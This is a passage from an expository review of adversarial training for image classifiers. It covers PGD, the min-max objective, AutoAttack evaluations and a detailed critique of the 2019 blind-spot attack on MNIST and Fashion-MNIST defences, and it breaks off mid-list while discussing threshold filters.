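# The limits of adversarial training: blind-spot attacks and robustness to unseen attacks

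## What adversarial training does and what it promises

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm searches for small changes to each example that make the model err, and the model trains on the changed examples with their correct labels. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers and later applied it to language models and programs that play Go. Models trained this way resist attacks that defeat ordinary models, but it is much less clear how far this resistance extends beyond the examples and attacks used in training.

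An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still get it right. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) presented the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, recognised correctly, and moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007 on the network's own scale, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but the classifier's answer changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the picture.

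The pattern of ups and downs came from the network itself. A classifier has a loss, a number that grows as the probability it assigns to the correct label shrinks. Training computes how the loss responds to each of the model's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attack keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss responds to each pixel (the gradient) and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the size of the effect by addition. If a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average magnitude m, this attack moves the score by εmn. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is about 150,000, so steps of 0.007 move the score by about 1,000m. Random noise of the same size makes a poor attack because its effects on the score mostly cancel out.

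### Perturbation sets, norms and budgets

A claim of robustness has to specify which changes the attacker may make, since an attacker with no limits could simply paste in a photograph of a gibbon. The permitted changes form the perturbation set, written Δ. Usually Δ contains every change δ whose size is at most ε, the budget, and three measures of size are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

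An image has three pixels with brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90, where 0 is black and 1 is white. An attacker changes them to 0.53, 0.16 and 0.90, so δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0). The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, 0.04. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The L1 norm is the total change, 0.07. The choice of norm matters because each norm allows different changes. With an L-infinity budget of 0.04, an attacker can make the change (0.04, 0.04, 0.04), but its L2 norm is about 0.07, which exceeds an L2 budget of 0.05. The change (0, 0.05, 0) fits within that L2 budget but exceeds the L-infinity budget.

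Norms are convenient, but they don't fully capture what looks the same to a person. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018), a set of notes from a lecture by Aleksander Mądry at MIT, lists other choices of Δ, including small rotations and displacements of pixels.

Much of the research uses five collections of labelled images:

- MNIST has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits.
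- Fashion-MNIST copies that format, with items of clothing in place of digits.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels each, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has colour photographs of digits cropped from pictures of buildings.
- ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs, in 1,000 classes in its usual version.

The usual budget varies widely between datasets. For MNIST, it is 0.3 in L-infinity on the 0-to-1 scale. This is large, but each MNIST pixel is close to either "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the altered digits. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses 8/255 (about 0.031) in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet.

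### The min-max objective and how PGD works

Goodfellow and colleagues already trained on attacked images, giving equal weight to the ordinary loss and to the loss after their one-step attack. The version that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal down as a single optimisation problem. For n training examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, a model with weights θ and a loss L, it reads

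$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the permitted change to the example that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even after that change. The order gives the attacker an advantage. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter with working code, explains that the attacker moves second and knows the weights exactly.

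For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at a useful scale, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the one-step attack with smaller steps and pulls the result back into the permitted region after each one. With an L-infinity budget and a step size s, one step is

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x^t+s\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)),\ x-\varepsilon,\ x+\varepsilon\big),$$

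where x is the original image and "clip" replaces any value beyond the two limits with the nearer limit. Go back to the image (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), with ε = 0.04 and s = 0.03. Suppose that the loss rises when the first and third pixels get brighter and the second gets darker. The first step gives (0.53, 0.17, 0.93), and every pixel is still within 0.04 of its original value. At this new point the attack computes the gradient afresh, and suppose the sign for the third pixel has flipped. The second step gives (0.56, 0.14, 0.90). Now two pixels have moved by 0.06, so the projection sets them back to 0.54 and 0.16. An L2 budget needs a different projection: if the total change is too long, the attack shrinks it to length ε and keeps its direction.

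Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10. In both cases the steps together could move a pixel past the budget, so projection is needed to keep it within the permitted region. They started each attack from a random point inside that region.

Each round of training draws a small batch of examples, runs PGD on each, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked versions, and adjusts the weights. The justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the ordinary gradient evaluated at the maximising point. Strictly, the theorem does not apply, because PGD finds only an approximate maximum and common network components have kinks where no derivative exists. In practice the procedure still lowers the loss on attacked examples, and the tutorial chapter reports that it works better the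 closer the attack comes to the true maximum.

Adversarial training offers a conditional guarantee that is unusually strong for machine learning. If the worst-case loss at an input is low enough, no change in Δ can fool the model there, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that attackers who rely on gradients alone would not do much better than PGD, because PGD runs from many starting points ended at very similar losses. Applying the guarantee requires checking whether the attack found anything close to the worst change and which inputs the average covers.

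### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under every change in Δ. Computing that exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs on which it fails. This count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can find harmful changes that the first one missed. Certified defences are training methods that yield a proof, for a given input, that no change in Δ alters the prediction. They give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is often well below the true figure.

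PGD can be a weak attack for purely numerical reasons. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to the fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a model assigns a probability very near 1 to the correct class, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it can cause this rounding and make the model look robust.

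Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from the class scores z,

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

or more exactly a variant of it aimed at one wrong class at a time. Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged, so the trick with large outputs no longer works. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients at all. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

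Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy fell only modestly, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so plain adversarial training did better in this test than many other defences. AutoAttack, too, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.50%. Restarting Square Attack from 30 random points lowered it further, to 7.40%.

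### Training data and everything else

Suppose now that the attack is as strong as anyone could wish. The objective above still averages over the n training examples and nothing else. That average is the empirical robust risk. Someone who uses the model cares about the population robust risk, the same worst-case loss averaged over the whole distribution D from which inputs come:

$$R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

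The population and training-set objectives are easy to confuse because their formulas are almost the same. Mądry and colleagues state their objective as an average over the data distribution D. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, replace D with the training set, which gives an objective that a computer can minimise. *Does Order Matter* (2026) defines the robust generalisation gap as the population risk minus the empirical risk. Experimenters usually report the gap as robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on new data from the same source.

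*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on the inner search and that current methods leave this gap unaddressed. That criticism would be too harsh for work on image classifiers, where several groups were adding training data to improve robustness by 2019. But the gap is a part of the problem that a stronger attack during training cannot solve by itself.

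### Where the protection can stop

The mildest test uses the same perturbation set on new examples from the same source. Minimizing the training objective does not by itself guarantee robustness even here. A classifier could give the right label everywhere within ε of each training image and a random label everywhere else. If the regions around differently labelled images do not overlap, this classifier would make no errors under attack on the training data, but it would only guess on new images outside those regions. Real networks do much better because what they learn near one image carries over to similar ones. How much carries over has to be measured on new images, since training accuracy does not show it.

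A model may pass that test and still fail on valid inputs that differ slightly from the usual ones, such as a digit written in somewhat fainter ink. Robust accuracy is an average over a test set, so rare failures barely change it. If one image in a thousand has a greyish background, a model that breaks under attack on every such image loses only a tenth of a percentage point, but an attacker who can choose the starting image can pick one of those. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal these failures either, since the model may classify the faint digit correctly until someone perturbs it. Zhang and colleagues call such inputs blind spots, and their blind-spot attack first moves an image into one and then perturbs it within a small budget.

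Other attacks, called unforeseen attacks, use kinds of perturbation that the training never included. The training objective takes its maximum over Δ, so changes outside Δ don't affect it. Rotating a digit by a few degrees can turn a pixel at the edge of a stroke from black to white, a change of nearly 1 where the MNIST budget permits 0.3. Even switching to a different norm can allow perturbations outside Δ. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the customary L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that L2 budget could change a single value by 0.5, nearly sixteen times as much as the L-infinity budget permits. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so even perfect robustness within one, on every possible input, would not guarantee robustness within the other.

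The tutorial chapter says that a model trained against one attack model should not be expected to withstand a completely different one. The obvious fix is to enlarge Δ, and the chapter describes training against several norms at once as a simple extension. It also says that the ideal set, all the images that a person would regard as reasonably the same, is extremely hard to characterise.

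## Distance from the training data and vulnerability: the 2019 measurements

Zhang and colleagues based their case for blind spots on a measurement of ordinary test images. Adversarial training attacks only the training images, so they expected it to protect only images close to those. A test image far from the training data should remain vulnerable to attack, even if the model classifies it correctly. On simple data such as MNIST, the training images cover most of the ways people write a digit. Photographs vary far more, and Zhang and colleagues supposed that many CIFAR-10 test images already lie in regions the training images don't cover.

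A network can have such gaps without an unusual design. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, studied a variant of the imaginary classifier described earlier, which is right within ε of each training image and guesses elsewhere. Their variant copies an ordinary classifier instead of guessing, so it labels new images correctly, but an attacker can fool it on many of them. They proved that a network can approximate this variant with relatively few extra parameters, roughly the number of training images times the number of pixels. For some data, a network that is also robust on new images needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

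Li and Li also trained a small network on 20 synthetic examples. Its robust accuracy was 100% on those examples and 17.5% on new ones, although it classified 98.5% of the new ones correctly without an attack. The setting was extreme because the attack budget equalled the size of the informative part of each input, so an attacker could erase that part. Taken literally, their construction also makes all inputs farther than ε from the training data equally vulnerable, which may not be true of real networks. Almost all new photographs are farther than ε from any training image. If robustness instead fades gradually with distance, some protection must carry over from each training image to its neighbours.

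### Measuring distance with a network's features

To look for such a trend, Zhang and colleagues needed to measure the distance between one image and a whole training set. The straight-line distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two images are. If a thin pen stroke moves two pixels to the side, every pixel it used to cover changes from ink to background, although the digit is the same. The researchers therefore compared images by their features, the numbers that a neural network computes in its later layers. They also considered estimating the density of the training data in feature space, but found that this worked poorly with hundreds or thousands of features per image.

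Their measure is the average distance to the nearest few training images:

$$d_k(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|h(x)-h(x_{(i)})\big\|_2 .$$

Here h(x) is the list of features of the test image x, and x₍₁₎ to x₍ₖ₎ are the k training images whose features are closest to h(x). The main experiments used k = 5.

Suppose a network computes only two features and a test image has the features (2, 1). Six training images have the features (2, 2), (4, 1), (2, 4), (−2, 1), (5, 5) and (10, 7). Their distances from the test image are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. The five smallest distances average 3, so d₅ = 3, and the sixth image doesn't affect it.

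### The trend within each dataset

Zhang and colleagues then attacked the test images of models trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. They used the L-infinity version of an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, and found that it usually needed smaller changes than PGD. Because gradients close to the original image can mislead an attack, they started it both from the image plus random noise and from a plain grey image. An attack counted as successful if it altered the classification with a change no larger than the limit used in training (0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10). They attacked only images the model had classified correctly, and all their success rates are shares of those images.

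They sorted the test images into bins by distance and computed the attack success rate in each bin. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most test images lay close to the training data and resisted attack, and the successful attacks were concentrated among the most distant images. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose steadily with distance. It did the same on a fourth dataset, photographs of German traffic signs, under the same budget of 8/255. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10 for a small network with a certified defence.

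This is the strongest part of the 2019 evidence because each chart compares many images under one model and one budget. Zhang and colleagues describe the correlation as strong but show it in bar charts without a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to tell how well distance predicts whether an attack on a single image will succeed. The most distant bins also hold few images, and some were too sparse to plot.

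The first of two checks on the distance measure concerns the network that supplies the features. If that network is the model under attack, an image might look distant only because the model handles it badly. Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurements with features from an ordinarily trained network, and the trend remained.

In the second check, on CIFAR-10, they raised k, the number of nearest training images averaged, from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 and again found similar results. The finding therefore depends less on an arbitrary choice of k, but the similarity also weakens their explanation. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so an average over the nearest 1,000 covers as many images as a fifth of a class. It measures how typical an image is and reveals little about whether a training image lies close by. If protection were purely local, the nearest few images should matter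 much more than the next several hundred.

The attack missed some weaknesses on CIFAR-10. It succeeded on 37.9% of the correctly classified images, and the model's clean accuracy was 87.0%, so about 54% of all test images were still classified correctly under attack. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model to 44.04%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 49%. Nearly a quarter of the vulnerable images were therefore probably counted as robust in the 2019 charts. If many of them lay close to the training data, the true trend is flatter than the published one.

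### Comparing whole datasets

The same hypothesis might explain why adversarial training works better on some datasets than on others. To test this, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the training and test sets of each dataset differ, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{train}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{test}})=\int p_{\mathrm{train}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{train}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{test}}(x)}\,dx .$$

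The divergence is zero if the two densities are identical and grows the more they differ. To estimate the densities, Zhang and colleagues compressed the features to a few dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items together, then placed a small smooth bump at every point and summed the bumps. They did this for each class separately and averaged the results. The table gives their figures for features from both kinds of network. "Normalised distance" is the average distance from a test image to the training set, rescaled to make datasets with different features comparable.

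| | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε (L-infinity) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Divergence, features from adversarially trained network | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.571 |
| Divergence, features from ordinarily trained network | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.143 |
| Normalised distance | 0.4233 | 0.3993 | 0.6715 |
| Attack success rate | 6.4% | 9.7% | 37.9% |
| Clean accuracy | 86.1% | 98.2% | 87.0% |

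The three datasets rank in the same order by divergence and by attack success. Zhang and colleagues concluded that robustness depends on how concentrated the data are rather than how hard they are to classify, since Fashion-MNIST had both the lowest clean accuracy and the lowest attack success rate.

The comparison can't support that conclusion. Three datasets fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and the normalised distance breaks the pattern because it is smaller for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST. The difference in budgets is a bigger problem, since the MNIST attacker could change each pixel three times as much as the Fashion-MNIST attacker. Zhang and colleagues chose the smaller budget because a larger one would have made the Fashion-MNIST model much less accurate, so the dataset's difficulty influenced the success rate through the choice of budget.

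Their appendix allows a fairer comparison because it uses the same attack budget for both datasets. For a certified defence by Wong and Kolter, they attacked unaltered test images with a budget of 0.1 and succeeded on 2.15% of the MNIST images and 6.85% of the Fashion-MNIST images. For a method by Sinha and colleagues, with an L2 budget of 2, the rates were 12.2% and 31.4%. Fashion-MNIST was therefore more vulnerable than MNIST, which contradicts the order of the divergences.

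The divergence also depends on its direction, and the direction used in the table suits the hypothesis poorly. It gives most weight to regions where training images are common, whereas a blind spot is a region where they are rare. Suppose that 99% of training images and 90% of test images have a white background, and the rest have a grey one. The divergence from training to test is 0.071. The divergence from test to training is 0.144, because it gives more weight to the grey images, which are ten times rarer in the training set.

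The training and test sets come from the same source, so their true divergence should be close to zero. Part of the measured value must therefore come from the limited number of images and the compression. The network may also contribute. On CIFAR-10, the estimate was four times as large with features from the adversarially trained network as with features from the ordinary one. A network that has memorised its training images may compute unusual features for them, and the divergence would then result from poor generalisation rather than cause it. Zhang and colleagues call the estimate a rough characterisation.

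### Distance between datasets as a predictor

Later researchers could deliberately vary the distance from the training data by training on artificial images. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) began by proving a limit on how much this distance can change robustness. They defined a model's average robustness as the mean distance from an image to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. If an image moves by some amount and keeps its label, its distance to the nearest error changes by at most that amount. So a model's average robustness on two datasets with the same mix of classes differs by at most the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that images must move within their classes to turn one dataset into the other.

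The bound guarantees similar robustness on data close to the training data, but robustness may or may not be lower on distant data. It uses the same distance metric that measures the attacker's changes, not a distance between features.

Sehwag and colleagues then took seven programs that generate images in the style of CIFAR-10, adversarially trained a network on a million images from each, and tested each network on the real test set. Robust accuracy ranged from 32.4% to 53.1%. They asked which measures could have predicted the ranking of the programs. Rankings based on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of two sets of features, were off by an average of 1.7 places per program. Rankings based on a nearest-neighbour measure, the one most like that of Zhang and colleagues, were off by 2.0. Random rankings of seven items are off by about 2.3, so the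 nearest-neighbour measure was hardly better than guessing.

The researchers' own measure, ARC, ranked all seven programs correctly. To compute it, they trained networks to tell artificial images from real ones while an attacker perturbed both. The two sets are close if small perturbations make them indistinguishable. The test covered only seven programs, and the same researchers designed both the test and the measure. Still, the result suggests that distance can predict failures of robustness if it reflects what an attacker can change, and that ordinary feature distances are unreliable.

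FID did better in a larger study. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss under attack from its size, the number of training images and their FID. The formula also predicted results for two sets of artificial images left out of the fit, although it fitted the worst images, with an FID of 35.54, poorly. With unlimited data and an unlimited model, it gives a loss of 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for images with an FID of zero. By this estimate, more images of the same kind can't make up for their distance from the real data. This result is compatible with that of Sehwag and colleagues, who compared generators with quite different flaws. Five of the seven image sets in the larger study came from a single generator run for different numbers of steps,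 so FID mostly tracked better and worse output from the same generator.

### Hard images as a rival explanation

None of this rules out a simpler explanation of the 2019 charts, that images far from the training data are just harder to classify. A photograph of a half-hidden cat, for example, is unlike most training images and also hard to recognize. The model may classify it correctly by only a narrow margin, so a small perturbation is enough to change the answer. Attacking only correctly classified images excludes those the model already gets wrong, but it keeps these narrow-margin cases.

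Attacks may even make some images ambiguous to people. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The researchers judged 727 of these, or 28%, invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object or resembled a different one. The human raters labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly and did much better on the originals. These figures are rough because the raters were few and all came from the research team, but they suggest that ambiguity accounts for a substantial minority of the failures.

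Difficulty also affects training. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) compared PGD training on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random and 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images. Test performance declined as training went on with the random images but not with the easiest, and the hardest images produced the worst overfitting. The three sets were the same size, so the number of images alone can't explain the difference. Similarly, in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019), networks trained on 5,000 typical images were harder to fool than networks trained on 5,000 mostly atypical ones, and about as robust as networks trained on the full dataset.

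*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a mechanism in which attacks make hard examples harder while barely affecting easy ones. Training adjusts a model most strongly for examples it gets wrong. For a simple two-class model with score s for the correct class, the adjustment is proportional to 1 − σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is the probability assigned to that class. This factor is 0.007 for an easy example with a score of 5 and 0.27 for a hard one with a score of 1. If an attack lowers both scores by 1, the factor rises to only 0.018 for the easy example but to 0.5 for the hard one.

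Lee and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often the model got them wrong during training. Late in adversarial training, after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, the model began to fit the 10,000 hardest training images, and its robust accuracy on test images began to fall quickly. Accuracy on the easy training images hardly changed, so they attribute the fall to memorisation of the hard ones. Larger perturbation budgets made the effect stronger. Removing hard images from the training set improved robust test accuracy by more than it improved clean accuracy in ordinary training.

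This result fits poorly with the distance hypothesis. With the features held fixed, deleting training images cannot bring a test image closer to the remaining ones, so if coverage were all that mattered, pruning should leave robustness unchanged or reduce it. However, in the pruning experiment that Lee and colleagues describe in most detail, the model had already trained on the hard images for 100 rounds, so it may have kept some benefit from them.

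Distance and difficulty also overlap too much for a correlation to separate them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that the training images that adversarially trained models misclassify and ordinary models get right tend to be atypical. It also describes work in which memorising harmless atypical images improved clean accuracy but barely affected robustness. We would expect this of a blind spot, where the model's answer is correct but vulnerable to attack, and it fits either explanation. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers and found that robust accuracy tends to be higher where the images of a class lie close together, and that adversarial examples are common in sparse regions. They also noted that most of the papers examine one property of the data at a time, although the properties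 are hard to change independently.

The logit margin, the gap between a model's highest and second-highest class scores, is a much simpler score that works well for predicting which images will fail. It requires neither the training data nor an attack. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 32 adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For each model, the paper reports the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen robust one. Guessing would give 50%. This chance was 93% to 98% for 30 of the models, and 67% and 83% for the other two. It was 95% for a model trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, but a threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged 23% of the robust ones.

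The margin predicts vulnerability because it estimates how close an image is to the boundary between two answers, and an image is vulnerable by definition if that boundary lies within ε of it. The margin is therefore not a rival cause to distance from the training data, which might be the reason some images lie near the boundary. Comparing images with equal margins would show whether the more distant ones still fail more often. If they don't, distance adds nothing to the margin's prediction, though it could still help explain why some margins are small.

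*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) applies margins to microscope slides of lung tumours. Ngnawé and colleagues had measured margins on test images from the same source as the training data and left other inputs to later research. Distance from the training data has already failed to predict vulnerability on such inputs. When Zhang and colleagues slightly altered the contrast of test images, the images became far easier to attack, but their distance from the training set hardly changed.

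## Changing contrast and background: the blind-spot attack

Zhang and colleagues used their blind-spot attack to create the altered images that the distance measure failed to flag. They moved MNIST digits into blind spots just by lowering the contrast a little and lightening the black background.

### Two steps and two limits

The first step rescales and shifts every pixel of a test image x:

$$x'=\alpha x+\beta .$$

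The factor α is 1 or slightly less and lowers the contrast. The shift β is zero or slightly more and brightens the whole image. Zhang and colleagues scale pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5, so on the 0-to-1 scale used above, a pixel of value p becomes αp + b, with b = 0.5 − 0.5α + β. An MNIST background is 0 and solid ink is 1, so the background becomes b and the ink becomes α + b. For α = 0.9 and β = 0, the background rises to 0.05 and the ink falls to 0.95. For α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the background rises to 0.30, a visible grey, and the ink stays at 1.

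The first step uses the same α and β for every test image. People can still read the digit in x′ easily and the model still classifies it correctly, so x′ is not an adversarial example. The second step is an ordinary attack that starts from x′ instead of x and looks for a small change δ that makes the model misclassify x′ + δ. Zhang and colleagues used the same Carlini and Wagner attack as in their distance measurements, and they again report success rates as shares of the correctly classified images.

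They counted successes under two limits. The first is ε, the budget used in training, which is 0.3 for MNIST. But a given change is larger relative to a digit with less contrast, so they also reported a stricter limit, αε. To see what it means, reverse the first step on the attacked image:

$$\frac{(x'+\delta)-\beta}{\alpha}=x+\frac{\delta}{\alpha}.$$

If no pixel of δ exceeds αε, no pixel of δ/α exceeds ε. A model that restored the usual contrast before classifying would therefore face almost nothing beyond the changes it had trained against. (The exception is small: an attacker can darken a grey background, but not a black one.)

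The results below are for the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues.

| α | β | Background b | Clean accuracy | Success, limit 0.3 | Success, limit 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
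| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. The mildest change, α = 0.9 and β = 0, raised the attack success rate from 9.7% to 75.2% with the full budget, but only to 15.2% under the stricter limit. Most of that increase therefore depends on giving the attacker the full budget on a digit with less contrast. The larger changes don't depend on the full budget. At α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, nearly every attack succeeded under either limit.

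Every x′ in the table is also within the training budget of its original, since no pixel changes by more than 0.30. Adversarial training teaches the model to tolerate changes of that size, which helps explain why it still classified x′ correctly. But this training gives no reason to expect the model to tolerate a second change on top of the first.

### Other models, including certified ones

The attack also worked on Fashion-MNIST and on two defences with mathematical guarantees. All the altered images in this table have α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, so the pixel value of a black background becomes 0.10.

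| Defence and dataset | Budget | Accuracy, original → altered | Success on originals | Success on altered images | Same, stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method, Fashion-MNIST | L-infinity, 0.1 | 86.1% → 86.2% | 6.40% | 62.60% | 55.95% |
| Wong and Kolter, MNIST | L-infinity, 0.1 | 97.5% → 97.4% | 2.15% | 86.35% | 80.70% |
| Wong and Kolter, Fashion-MNIST | L-infinity, 0.1 | 79.1% → 79.2% | 6.85% | 69.95% | 65.20% |
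| Sinha and colleagues, MNIST | L2, 2 | 98.7% → 98.4% | 12.20% | 58.90% | 45.60% |
| Sinha and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | L2, 2 | 88.5% → 87.8% | 31.40% | 69.10% | 62.85% |

The attack succeeds 86% of the time against Wong and Kolter's defence without contradicting its proof. Their method computes an upper bound on the worst loss that any permitted change can cause at a given image. If the bound is low enough, the prediction at that image is certified. Training lowers the bound at the training images but does not ensure that it is low at altered images, such as a digit on a grey background. The same computation can be run on an altered image x′, but it cannot certify the prediction where the attack succeeded, because a harmful change exists there. The high success rate therefore shows that few of the altered images could have been certified.

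Certification carries over to new images from the same source. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) report in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* that Wong and Kolter's defence certified 94.2% of the MNIST test images at a budget of 0.1. The guarantee of Sinha and colleagues instead limits the average loss over all data distributions close to the training data, but it too starts from the training images.

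### Images made from scratch

Song and colleagues had already attacked the same kinds of defence without starting from a real image. They trained a generator, a network that turns a requested digit and a list of random numbers into a picture. They adjusted the random numbers until the target model misclassified the picture but a second classifier still recognised the requested digit. This second classifier was trained together with the generator. Five paid workers labelled each picture, and their majority vote determined whether it showed that digit.

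The workers accepted 88.8% of the pictures made to fool Wong and Kolter's certified defence, and 85.2% of those aimed at the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues. Song and colleagues call these percentages success rates, but they can't be compared with the success rates in the tables above. In the test of the certified defence, every picture fooled the model by construction, so the 88.8% is the share that the workers judged to be valid digits.

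Zhang and colleagues interpret such pictures as lying in blind spots that the training images don't cover. This interpretation fits only loosely, because the model misclassifies the pictures even before anyone perturbs them. Song and colleagues ran a check that is useful for both attacks. They gave the valid pictures that had fooled Mądry's network to a network of the same design with ordinary training, and it classified 95.1% of them correctly. The pictures were therefore not especially hard to classify, and the weakness was specific to the network they were made to fool.

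### Threshold filters as an explanation

Zhang and colleagues again attribute the results to a lack of similar training images, and Xiong and colleagues cite the attack in their survey as evidence of this. But a known peculiarity of the MNIST model may explain the results more simply.

Mądry and colleagues inspected the networks they had released for a public attack challenge, including the "secret" one that Zhang and colleagues later attacked. The first layer had 32 filters, small patterns of weights that normally combine neighbouring pixels. The adversarially trained networks used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter processes one pixel at a time and computes max(0, ap − c), which is zero until the pixel value p passes the threshold c/a. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports similar filters in another MNIST network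 trained against L-infinity attacks, but found no consistent relation between their number and the network's performance.

This is a good trick for MNIST. According to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), about 82% of the pixels are close to 0 and 8% close to 1. Suppose that a filter has its threshold at 0.3 and a = 1:

- A black background pixel starts at 0. The attacker can raise it to 0.30, and the filter still outputs 0.
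- A grey pixel of 0.05 also gives 0 when nobody attacks it. The rest of the network receives the same signal as from a black background, so accuracy doesn't suffer.
- The attacker can raise that grey pixel to 0.35, and now the filter outputs 0.05.

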